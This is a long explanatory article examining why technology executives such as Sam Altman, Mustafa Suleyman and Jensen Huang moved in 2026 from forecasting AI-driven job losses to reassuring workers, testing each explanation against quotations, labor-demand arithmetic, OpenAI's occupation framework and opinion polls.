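# Why CEOs stopped publicly threatening to replace workers with AI

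## The June 2026 report and what executives had said before

For much of the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the best-known technology executives publicly predicted that AI would take over paid work, and some said which occupations and when. In spring 2026, several of them began to say that AI would help workers do their jobs. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, published in mid-June, compares the older and newer remarks and describes a change from warning to something like pacification.

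The subtitle joins two quotations from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In 2015 he said, "My job is to help people destroy jobs." In May 2026 he said, "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," because he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, in fields such as law, finance, consulting or software. Gizmodo attributes the new tone mainly to AI's unpopularity and local resistance to data centers.

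### Tasks, jobs and who is speaking

Much of the dispute over what these executives meant depends on the difference between a task, which is one piece of work, such as reading a medical scan, and a job, which includes all of a role's tasks and responsibilities. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that radiologists read scans but also consult with other physicians and monitor patients, and that some perform procedures by hand.

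Automation means AI does a task in place of a person, for example when software reads a scan and no radiologist looks at it. Augmentation means AI helps a person do the task, for example when software marks a suspicious spot and the radiologist then reads the scan faster or more accurately. Either may lead to displacement, in which people lose work or never get hired because AI does what they would have done.

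A forecast that mentions only tasks can still imply a great deal about jobs. If AI takes over half the hours in an accountant's week and the firm's clients want no more accounting than before, the firm needs half as many accountants, although the job of accountant still exists. More generally, if AI automates a share *s* of the hours, the number of workers holds steady only when the amount of work that customers buy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Customers would have to buy twice as much work if AI takes half the hours, and five times as much if it takes four-fifths. "Tasks, not jobs" is therefore a good answer to somebody who thinks an occupation will vanish, but not to somebody asking how many people will work in it.

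It also matters whether executives are talking about their own staff. An employer discussing its own headcount is describing something close to a plan, while an AI seller's comments about the future of lawyers are predictions about other people's staff. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sells AI and gains when customers believe that it can do a lot. Marianne Lake, who runs consumer banking at JPMorgan, spoke as an employer when she told investors in 2025 that, with AI's help, the bank might need a tenth fewer people in operations and account services. That example comes from a Washington Post story that Slashdot's *CEOs Have Started Warning* summarizes. Microsoft is both a seller and an employer.

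### The quotations and their dates

Gizmodo compares earlier and later remarks from four men. For Huang's earlier remarks, the table below uses the dates in the original reports, which differ from Gizmodo's account.

| Speaker | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015: "My job is to help people destroy jobs." <br>2023, The Atlantic: "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." | 26 May 2026, bank conference in Sydney: "I'm delighted to be wrong about this" |
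| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI, later Microsoft AI | January 2024, Davos: "these are fundamentally labor replacing tools" <br>February 2026, Financial Times: "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI," within 12 to 18 months | 8 June 2026, The Verge's podcast: "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs." |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 12 February 2024, Dubai: "create computing technology such that nobody has to program" <br>9 June 2025, London: programming an AI "is like the way you program a person" | 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast: "we're going to run out of software engineers"; "The job of a radiologist is patient care." |
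| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | 2025, Punchbowl News: "really be straight up" about "cohorts that potentially get displaced" | April 2026, San Francisco Standard: "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible" |

The context of Altman's 2015 line is the hardest to establish. Gizmodo doesn't give the occasion, though its article from a few weeks earlier, *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job*, adds that he lamented the fact and decided to carry on anyway. In 2015 he was president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, so he may have meant the companies he was backing. While in that post, he also told a New York Times conference that AI might replace most jobs as we know them and that new "human to human jobs" would follow, according to Tangermann's *Y Combinator CEO*.

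The 2023 quotation comes from the magazine profile *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (Andersen, 2023). Altman was contradicting colleagues in the field who, he said, pretend that AI is "only going to be a supplement." But by June of that year he was already distinguishing tasks from jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected AI to handle ten-minute tasks someday and then hour-long ones, but for the time being to make workers "dramatically more efficient" rather than replace them. In an August 2025 podcast, he said both that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" and that a new graduate should feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history" (Fortune, 2025). Altman had therefore been predicting both lost jobs and better work for years before the supposed switch, and quoting only his gloomier lines makes the earlier period look more uniform than it was.

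Altman withdrew less in May 2026 than the subtitle suggests. He was speaking on a conference stage in Sydney to Matt Comyn, the chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, not to Reuters, as Gizmodo has it. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, and that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse." He also said of the danger he had once described that "it still may" be real, which Gizmodo's June article omits. He cited no employment figures, and his admission concerned how many entry-level jobs AI had eliminated "by now." The 2023 forecast gave no date or number, and nothing he said in Sydney contradicts it.

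Suleyman's remark at Davos lost more of its context in the 2026 article. He was then running a start-up, Inflection AI, and had not yet joined Microsoft. A television interviewer asked whether AI would replace humans at work "in massive amounts," and Gizmodo's own January 2024 report, *DeepMind Co-Founder*, gives his answer at length. He was speaking of the long term, "over many decades," and of what would happen if society left the tools "completely to the market." The 2026 article keeps the phrase about labor-replacing tools but drops both conditions. *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a 'fundamentally labor replacing' tool* (Daniel, 2024) reports that in the same interview he expected AI to "augment us and make us smarter and more productive" for a couple of decades.

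His forecast of February 2026 was much more alarming than that. He told the Financial Times to expect "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks," and named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives the full wording. The newspaper also used the word "tasks" in its own post of 12 February, which TechSpot reproduces, but other outlets took this as a forecast about careers. A day later, Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were "out of luck."

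So Suleyman described his words correctly when an interviewer for The Verge read the forecast back to him in June. In the transcript, Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, the host is unpersuaded, because a sentence that opens with white-collar work and lists four professions sounds like a forecast about professions. Suleyman replied that automating most tasks would free people for the parts of the job that need judgment. That may happen, but his clarification takes back less of the forecast than it seems to. If "most" means more than half of a lawyer's hours, law firms would have to sell more than twice as much legal work to keep every lawyer busy, and Suleyman gave no estimate of demand.

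Suleyman didn't present it as a change of mind either. When the host suggested that political pushback had softened the whole industry's stance, he asked whether his own beliefs had changed in six months and said, "The answer is no." Over a longer period, anywhere from a few years to 20, he still expected automation to reach "tasks, jobs, roles, activity, and everything that we do." Gizmodo says he was walking back his position but quotes neither statement.

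Gizmodo presents two of Huang's remarks as if he had made both in 2025, but only one dates from that year. He made the remark about programming a person in a speech at London Tech Week on 9 June 2025. In CNBC's report, republished by Newsio, Huang argues that anybody can now instruct a computer in plain language: "just ask it nicely." Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned to Code* also presents the speech as good news for people who cannot program. Huang made the other remark, that nobody should have to program, at a government summit in Dubai. The HR Observer's *Jensen Huang on AI* (2024) gives the date as 12 February 2024.

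The Dubai speech is nevertheless better evidence for Gizmodo's case. Huang recalled the standard advice that young people should study computer science and said the truth was "almost exactly the opposite." NVIDIA published the passage on its own blog. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* shows how listeners took it. Two years later, he complained about people who discourage others from becoming software engineers. One can reconcile the two positions, since engineers do more than write code, but a student who followed his earlier advice might fairly feel that the later advice came late.

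Neither of his 2026 remarks answered a question about jobs. In *Jensen Huang*, the transcript published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the first comes up in a discussion of supply bottlenecks. Huang said the hardest to fix was the shortage of plumbers and electricians, then turned to "doomers," his word for people who predict disaster from AI, and their talk of the end of work. The line about radiologists and patient care comes much later, in an argument over whether Nvidia should sell its chips to China, where Huang objected to frightening the United States until "everybody hates AI." His distinction between jobs and tasks was part of a wider case against alarm about AI, which he made while defending his company's sales.

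Gizmodo's short extracts from Punchbowl News show Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, asking in 2025 for candor about the groups of workers whom AI might displace. On 17 April 2026, as AI leaders were facing personal attacks, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reported his complaint that frightening ideas "do have consequences." He wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. A company can do both, so Lehane did not contradict himself, but he did change what he was asking the industry to talk about.

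Of the four, only Altman said he had been wrong. Suleyman said others had misread him, while Huang and Lehane objected to how other people talk.

### Four meanings of "threat"

Gizmodo's headline calls the older statements threats. That one word covers at least four kinds of statement, and different evidence would count against each.

A forecast about the economy predicts what will happen to overall employment, so employment data can show it to be wrong. Altman's 2023 statement is a forecast, but it is too vague for data to disprove. Suleyman's February 2026 forecast comes due between February and August 2027, so its deadline had not arrived as of early December 2026. Altman was judging an old forecast when he spoke in Sydney, and Suleyman narrowed a recent one in June.

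When a warning is meant to prompt preparation, a calm labor market proves little about whether the warning was sound, because governments and workers may have acted on it and prevented the harm. Suleyman gave this kind of warning at Davos when he named the condition under which AI would replace labor and said that we should think hard about it. Lehane's call for candor in 2025 was another. The later remarks of Huang and Lehane also belong here, though they warn against the warnings themselves. Huang claims that talk of doomed professions will cause harm by leaving a country short of radiologists and engineers. One could test this claim by looking at applications to training programs.

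Some statements are boasts to investors or customers about how much the product can do or how modern the company is. Huang's remarks in Dubai and London come closest. He was telling officials in Dubai to build AI infrastructure, and his company sells the chips for it. Suleyman's February forecast was also partly a pitch, because in the same interview he talked about the large share of the business market that Microsoft expected such AI to capture, as TechSpot noted. Altman's 2015 line fits none of the four kinds well, because it could be a boast or a confession depending on whether he said it with pride or regret.

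In the last kind of statement, an executive tells employees that the company will need fewer of them. This is the closest to an ordinary threat, because the executive has the power to carry it out. None of the quotations in the table are of this kind, but executives did make such statements. In June 2025, for example, Amazon's chief executive told employees that he expected AI to shrink the company's workforce. In the story that Slashdot summarizes, Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, called these announcements "a message to shareholders and board members" as much as to employees.

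The quotations therefore show a change in how AI sellers talk about other people's jobs, but they can't show whether employers stopped talking about cutting their own staff. The distinction matters because the Reuters story on Altman's change of mind lists companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs, including the Commonwealth Bank, whose conference he was addressing.

### How far the article can be trusted

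Gizmodo's article is a commentary that selects quotations to make a point. It doesn't count how many executives spoke about jobs in each period or how many changed their tone. Altman's remarks of June 2023 and Suleyman's at Davos contradict its claim that tech executives had "a singular message" before 2026. The argument about tasks also predated Suleyman's June interview. Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI and jobs* had recently included a version of it from Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box.

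The headline says "CEOs," but Lehane is a policy executive, Brad Smith, whom the article also quotes, is Microsoft's president, and Jeff Bezos appears as Amazon's founder. The article includes only recent, cheerful remarks from Smith and Bezos, so it doesn't show that either man changed his message. Meta is the only company it discusses mainly as an employer, and the evidence there is an action, Meta's recording of how its employees work in order to train AI models.

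Other outlets reported the same shift. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) described it on 11 June, naming Altman, Suleyman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal followed with a story that some reposts also date to 11 June. PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* dates it to Monday, 6 July, which is probably right because the weekday matches the date. Business Insider and Axios published similar accounts between June and August. These articles are weaker corroboration than their number suggests, because Gizmodo, Mousicos and the Journal all quote Altman from the same appearance in Sydney. But the Journal also quoted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had cut about 8,000 jobs in May, as saying that if companies concentrate on making people more productive, there should "in theory" be more jobs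 in the future.

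## The case that executives corrected a wrong forecast

On the most charitable reading, the executives made a prediction, saw it fail and admitted it. TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* took Altman's remarks in Sydney this way and called them "surprisingly candid." The argument has four premises:

1. Executives expected AI to eliminate many office jobs early, starting with entry-level ones.
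2. By spring 2026, AI had eliminated far fewer than they expected.
3. They learned why.
4. They said so in public.

If all four premises are true, the new tone needs no other explanation. But they come close to all being true only for Altman, among the four men Gizmodo compares, and even in his case the evidence for the first is largely his own memory. Moneywise's *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI* quotes him as saying on his brother's podcast in 2025 that "a lot of jobs will go away," but that remark gives no date for the losses. He said publicly how soon he had expected them only when he said that they hadn't come. His account is probably true, since others in his industry were giving dates at the time.

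The second premise needs a small qualification, because some jobs were lost. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate from earlier in 2026 that AI was removing about 11,000 net jobs a month in the most affected American industries. That loss is very small compared with the elimination of whole categories of office work.

### What Altman said he had learned

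Altman told the Sydney conference that he now understood more about why the losses hadn't happened and that his "intuitions were just off," Reuters reported. He discussed two possible explanations, which have quite different implications for the future.

One came from briefly letting AI write his emails, text messages and replies on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of the replies were identified as coming from "Sam's AI." He found this "surprisingly dehumanising to watch," Morrissey reported in *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*, and he went back to answering some of the messages himself. Although messages take up "a huge amount" of his time, he couldn't imagine handing them over to AI anytime soon. He concluded that people care about dealing with other people, and that many jobs have a "human part" that AI will not replace. He said the experience had changed his view of AI's effect on jobs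 "in both positive and negative ways."

This is thin evidence for a claim about the labor market. People value a message from the head of OpenAI partly because he wrote it, but someone asking an insurer about a late payment may not care who answers. Altman's forecast was also about entry-level office jobs, and customers don't see a lot of junior work. A client who insists on talking to a human lawyer may be happy for software to check the footnotes. So the "human part" better explains why senior, client-facing people keep their jobs than why juniors have kept theirs.

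The other explanation was slow adoption. Commonwealth Bank's *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), the host's account of the conversation, reports that Altman called the models "incredibly smart" but said economic adoption was "still very early." He said companies hadn't worked out how people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should work together, and nobody had "a playbook" for deploying coding tools quickly and securely across a company. He also warned against pretending that the changes were far away, which he called "psychologically convenient."

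A preference for human contact could protect jobs for as long as it lasts, but slow adoption protects them only until companies catch up. If slow adoption explains most of what happened, Altman was wrong about the timing but may still be right that AI will replace workers.

His later statements fit slow adoption better. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published in early September, he said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody." In October, he told an interviewer from Stanford's business school that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster than people. He said it would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but that this would happen more slowly than many expect. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic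 disappointment' in Gen Z* that Altman advised students to try building new businesses with AI.

Altman therefore withdrew his forecast of how quickly the change would come, along with the prospect of a global "jobs apocalypse," which he attributed to "some of the companies in our space." He did not withdraw the prediction that AI will take over much of what people now do for a living. The wording "as people do them today" means the jobs could survive in another form, but he hasn't said how many people would hold them.

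People who think the correction was sincere can point to how Altman handled his old warning. He brought up the miss himself and didn't rule out the risk, whereas a company that only wanted to drop an awkward forecast could have stopped repeating it. He also didn't apologize for the warning, and told Comyn that OpenAI tries "to think out loud" and that he preferred "too much transparency and occasionally being wrong."

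### Suleyman's claim that he said "tasks"

Suleyman fits the argument less well because he denies having made a mistake. In the interview with Decoder, he defended his distinction between tasks and jobs, saying labor economists have long used it. His examples of tasks were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. He also said the jobs could be expected to survive because efficient office technology has tended to make everybody busier, which he called the "revenge effects of efficiency," and because people try more ideas at once when ideas are easier to carry out.

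He did say "tasks," but some people overlooked the word. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, describes AI automating "all white-collar work." A column from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), described his forecast as meaning that AI would completely absorb people's jobs. He said neither, and anyone who concluded that there would be no lawyers by August 2027 went beyond his words.

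But he had said that AI would "fully" automate most of the tasks, which means more than helping lawyers work faster. A careful listener could fairly conclude that within 18 months a law firm could handle its current caseload with a minority of its current lawyers, even if new business might keep the others employed.

The examples Suleyman gave in June are also much narrower than the forecast he was defending. Few lawyers would fear for their careers if told that AI will write their emails. His February forecast covered nearly everything professionals do, so a junior employee who spends all day on such tasks had good reason to interpret it as a forecast about jobs.

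The distinction between tasks and jobs predates Suleyman's June comments, though. The Decoder contrasted his original forecast, when it reported it, with the view of his boss, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, who thought AI might automate existing mental tasks while new, more demanding ones appeared. Suleyman's June position is close to Nadella's. It supports the idea that jobs can outlast their tasks, but it isn't an example of an executive correcting a forecast.

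### Huang's radiologists

Huang makes the most developed argument that workers can lose tasks without losing their jobs. He says a job has a purpose, which its tasks and tools serve. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, reported by Fortune (2026), he told worried workers that a job's purpose and its tasks and tools are "related, not the same." His example, which people can check, is the radiologist, whose purpose is patient care.

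In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He has since said that he spoke too broadly. Huang said at Y Combinator's Startup School in July 2026 that hospitals instead needed more radiologists and nurses, because AI let them admit more patients from their backlog.

The employment figures support the first half of this claim. The number of practicing radiologists in the United States rose by about 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, according to research described in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Relative to population, the increase was slight, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports a rise of 17.3 percent from 2014 to 2023. The two counts cover different years,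 but neither suggests that the profession is disappearing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports projections that the workforce will grow by another 26 to 40 percent by 2055, depending on how many training places hospitals add.

It is much less clear that AI caused any of the growth. Both counts stop in 2022 or 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, and ACR attributes the pressure on radiologists to an aging population, rising scan volumes and doctors leaving the field. It describes AI as something practices are adopting in the hope of relief. But Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, quotes Anna Gregg, a medical graduate about to begin a radiology fellowship, who doesn't expect AI to help radiologists read scans faster in the near term. If AI hasn't yet taken over reading scans, radiology's growth isn't evidence of what happens to a job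 after AI takes over its main task, though it does show that Hinton's inference was unsafe.

There is little support for Huang's other claim, that gloomy predictions cause shortages by scaring students away. *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Synthesis Health, reports that hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in the 2026 round and filled 97.6 percent of them, leaving about 30 empty. ACR found that the share of radiologists leaving each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, which in a workforce of 38,000 means more than 500 additional departures a year. Fear of AI may have put off some applicants (the post mentions a slight dip in interest), but it can explain only a small part of the shortage.

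Huang also accepts a limit to his argument. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told the podcast host Joe Rogan in December 2025, according to Fortune. When a job is little more than one routine task, automating that task eliminates the job. That matters for entry-level office work, because firms often hire juniors to do a few routine tasks while they learn the rest of the job.

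### When cheaper work means more workers

Huang's point about the backlog of patients is a version of the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. When something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total use of the input rises, and in Huang's argument the input is human labor. He makes the same argument about software engineers. He says companies have so many unbuilt ideas that if AI does the programming, they will hire more engineers to pursue them.

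We can calculate whether that happens. Suppose 100 lawyers each work 2,000 hours a year and together write 20,000 contracts, spending 10 hours on each. AI then cuts the time per contract to 5 hours.

| Contracts sold per year | Growth in demand | Hours of work needed | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | none | 100,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 150,000 | 75 |
| 40,000 | 100% | 200,000 | 100 |
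| 50,000 | 150% | 250,000 | 125 |

If each lawyer can do twice as much work, demand has to double for the number of lawyers to stay the same, and more than double for it to rise. Even if demand grows by half, a quarter of the lawyers lose their jobs.

Elasticity measures how strongly customers respond to prices. It is the percentage change in the quantity they buy divided by the percentage change in price. Ignoring the minus sign, an elasticity of 1.5 means that a 10 percent price cut raises sales by about 15 percent. If lawyers' time is the whole cost of a contract and the firm passes on the entire saving, the price halves. With a constant elasticity *e*, sales are then multiplied by 2^*e*, and the number of lawyers needed is 100 × 2^(*e* − 1). That is 71 lawyers at an elasticity of 0.5, 100 at 1, and 141 at 1.5. Under these generous assumptions, employment rises when elasticity is above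 1 and falls when it is below.

These assumptions often fail. If half the price of a contract covers rent, insurance and software, halving the lawyers' time lowers the price by only a quarter. Sales must still double to keep all 100 lawyers busy, which now requires an elasticity of about 2.4. And if the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and customers have no reason to buy more.

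Demand for some services barely responds to price. A household files one tax return a year no matter how cheap accountants become, and a town doesn't have more fires if firefighters cost less.

AI may also keep improving. If the labor in a contract falls from 10 hours to 1, demand must grow tenfold to keep lawyers' total hours the same, and if it falls to six minutes, demand must grow a hundredfold. Once AI can do the whole job, additional sales create no work for lawyers. The paradox holds only if people remain necessary for some part of each contract, which would have to be Altman's "human part".

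Even when total employment doesn't fall, the people who lose jobs may not get the new ones. A firm can cut staff this year, while new customers may take several years to appear. The extra contracts may need an experienced lawyer to check them but no junior to draft them, so the profession could grow even as its entry-level jobs decline.

Jeff Bezos makes a stronger claim than Huang. In Paris in June 2026, he said that AI would cause "a labour shortage" and create almost endless demand for builders and entrepreneurs, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job*. For that to happen, demand would have to grow past the break-even point across most of the economy, and fast enough that employers couldn't find enough workers. Bezos, who runs an AI company called Prometheus, didn't estimate that growth in the remarks The Next Web reports. He also doesn't appear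 to have changed his mind, since neither that article nor Gizmodo quotes an earlier forecast of mass job losses from him. His optimism is an opinion about demand and doesn't explain why other executives changed theirs.

### OpenAI's own estimate

A month before Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI published an attempt to work out where demand would grow enough. Richmond (2026) wrote *The AI jobs transition framework* for the company's economic research team, with a foreword by OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. OpenAI then posted a summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), under the heading of global affairs, which is Lehane's department. The framework covers 921 occupations and about 148 million American jobs.

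It starts from AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or already does. Besides whether AI can do a meaningful share of the work, it considers whether a person is still central to delivering the work or answering for it, and whether demand will grow enough to absorb the productivity gain if the service gets cheaper. The full report also considers whether people already use AI for these tasks, and checks this against ChatGPT conversations. It uses the answers to sort occupations into four outcomes. The examples below come from OpenAI's summary.

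| Outcome | Share of jobs | Why an occupation falls here | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, few tasks need a person, and demand won't grow enough | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Reorganization | 24% | AI can do much of the work and a person remains necessary, but demand won't grow enough | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
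| Growth with AI | 12% | AI can do much of the work and lower costs bring in enough new demand | Tutors, mental-health counselors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | AI can do little of the core work so far, or the signs are mixed | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

The coverage was favorable. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) first reported the findings, and National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* called the paper "insightful." Richmond warns that the shares are not forecasts of job losses. Still, they offer limited comfort, because employment may fall in the reorganizing group too. Lawyers, for example, can remain indispensable while each firm needs fewer of them. AI may reduce headcount in both the reorganizing and higher-risk groups, which together hold 42 percent of jobs, or about 62 million, compared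 with about 18 million in the group that could grow.

The framework gives mixed support to Huang's case for software engineers. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations whose customers respond most strongly to lower prices, as Huang's argument requires. But OpenAI's summary uses them as an example of jobs that will reorganize, the group in which demand doesn't grow enough.

OpenAI estimated the demand responses by asking its own GPT-5.4 models how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. Nobody measured the responses directly, and Richmond says the estimates are rough indicators and no substitute for causal evidence. The charted estimates run from 0 to about 1.8. If labor is only half the price, as in the second version of the contract example, an occupation would need 2.4 to keep its staff when AI halves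 the work, and none on the chart reaches that. Richmond notes that AI could also raise demand by making services better or quicker to get, which price alone doesn't capture, but that it could also cut costs so far that no plausible growth in demand would make up for it.

The framework also makes little use of the lesson Altman drew from his inbox. It counts a person as necessary when the job requires physical action, legal or professional responsibility, or a close relationship, as in teaching or care. Court reporters, for instance, score very high on exposure, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript. Richmond deliberately leaves out the general preference for talking to a person, citing customer service as a job where many people have it. If the report had counted that preference, it might have put fewer jobs in the highest-risk group.

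The usage figures fit Altman's other explanation, slow adoption, much better. In the jobs at higher risk, AI could in theory help with tasks that fill 90 percent of working time, but ChatGPT conversations from the second half of 2025 reflected tasks that fill only about 24 percent of it. The conversations came from consumer accounts, so they miss a lot of AI use inside companies. A gap that wide can explain why job losses hadn't come by then, but it also leaves a lot of room for them to come later.

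### Does a missed date refute the forecast?

Critics of this explanation can object that the forecast may have been wrong only about timing, and that the job losses could still come. Models kept improving after Altman spoke in May, and he has said that much more capable ones are on the way.

The best reply is that Altman got more than the date wrong. He said that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology. If so, the technology advanced roughly as expected but the predicted job losses did not follow, which is evidence against the assumption that employers will need fewer people once AI can do the work. Other predictions of job losses depend on the same assumption, including those whose dates are still ahead, so people should trust them less. Forecasters could postpone the date each time, but then no outcome could show that they were wrong.

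The missed forecast is strong evidence against fast displacement, but it doesn't help distinguish slow displacement from none, because few visible losses by mid-2026 would be likely in either case. Suppose that in 2023 someone thought AI was equally likely to displace many office workers quickly, slowly or never. Suppose also that few visible losses by mid-2026 had a 20 percent chance of happening under quick displacement and a 90 percent chance under each of the other two possibilities. After seeing few losses, this person should put 10 percent on quick displacement and 45 percent on each of the others. The chance of large losses sooner or later falls from 67 percent to 55 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but any similar ones would give the same pattern.

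Only the reasons the forecast missed can show whether the job losses will never come or will just come slowly, and the correction view is weakest on those reasons. If most jobs continue to need people, or if demand grows past the break-even point, that would suggest the losses will never come. Slow adoption suggests they will come slowly, and so do Altman's remarks at Stanford. When asked in Sydney whether AI was producing measurable gains in productivity and revenue, Altman said it would take a little longer, but that he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking a year later. If companies have those gains by May 2027 and are still hiring juniors, it will be much harder to attribute the missing job losses to slow adoption.

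## The case that executives changed the message to protect their companies

Gizmodo and other critics argue that executives changed their message because talk of disappearing jobs was increasingly hurting AI companies, and a message about AI helping workers serves those companies better. If they are right, executives would have made the change even if nothing in the labor market had justified it.

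An executive who expects AI to eliminate some jobs and create others can sound more optimistic just by talking less about the losses, so the argument doesn't require anyone to have lied.

Chris Lehane of OpenAI came closest to stating the motive himself. He complained to the San Francisco Standard about talk that was "not necessarily responsible" roughly a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, Angelo reports. "This is not fun and games," Lehane said. He criticized both the "doomers" and the people who promise everyone a beachside home and time to paint watercolors. But he also said extreme predictions "haven't come to fruition," so his objection was about accuracy as well as danger.

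In May, Lehane's concern was more openly commercial. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) reports that he feared AI was becoming unpopular and thought bad politics could crush AI companies that didn't share the wealth they create. These companies want light regulation and government contracts, and an angry public makes both harder to get. His model was Alaska, which shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. People need such payments most if AI reduces what they earn, so the proposal doesn't suggest he had stopped expecting disruption.

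### Public opinion

Six polls from 2026 measured American opinion around the time the message changed, but their questions differed. NBC News (2026) asked registered voters to rate their feelings about AI, without mentioning jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would increase or decrease job opportunities. CBS News (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the number of jobs in the United States, and Pew specified the next 20 years. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a poll about people's own households. In August, CBS News and YouGov asked about economic opportunities for most people; Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* gives the result, and WKMG ClickOrlando's *Poll* (2026) gives the margin of error.

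| Poll in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February to 3 March | 1,000 registered voters, ±3.1 points | 26% positive about AI, 27% neutral, 46% negative |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 March | U.S. adults | 70% expect fewer job opportunities |
| CBS News/YouGov, 13–15 May | 2,064 adults, ±2.7 | 65% expect fewer jobs, 18% more, 17% no effect |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 8 June | 4,531 adults, ±2 | 53% fear that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work; 37% don't |
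| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults, ±1.8 | 71% expect fewer jobs, 5% more, 10% little difference |
| CBS News/YouGov, 12–14 August | 2,287 adults, ±2.6 | 61% expect fewer economic opportunities, 21% more |

Voters in the NBC poll rated 14 people, groups and subjects, and only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance of positive and negative ratings than AI. In a separate question, 57 percent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

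CBS's May poll found that 78 percent of adults thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, while 68 percent thought they were trying to make people's tasks easier. (People could say yes to both.) 83 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans thought the companies were trying to replace workers, so the companies couldn't count on either party's voters to defend them.

Polls show that AI companies faced a worried public, but they don't fit the critics' timing as well. The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI reached 52 percent in 2023 and was still 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI, concerned it*. The public was therefore about as worried in the summer of 2023, when The Atlantic quoted Altman as saying that jobs would go away, "full stop," as it was in 2026, when he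 said he was delighted to be wrong. AI's general unpopularity can't explain why he changed his tone in 2026 rather than in 2023.

Fear about jobs grew. Pew's figure of 71 percent was up from 64 percent in August 2024, and among adults under 30 it rose from 61 to 73 percent. Quinnipiac's rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent less than a year later. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI had cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. But fear about jobs was widespread well before the executives responded to it. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reported that 71 percent of adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025 were already concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently."

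The June Pew poll and the August CBS poll also came too late to have prompted Altman's remarks in May. If anything, they suggest that the reassurance hadn't worked yet.

### Data centers and graduation ceremonies

Opposition to data centers fits the critics' timing better because it surged just before the change. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centers in six weeks, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Data Center Watch sells research on this opposition, and its total combines delayed projects with blocked ones, but even a delay is expensive for a company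 that needs data centers to train and run its models.

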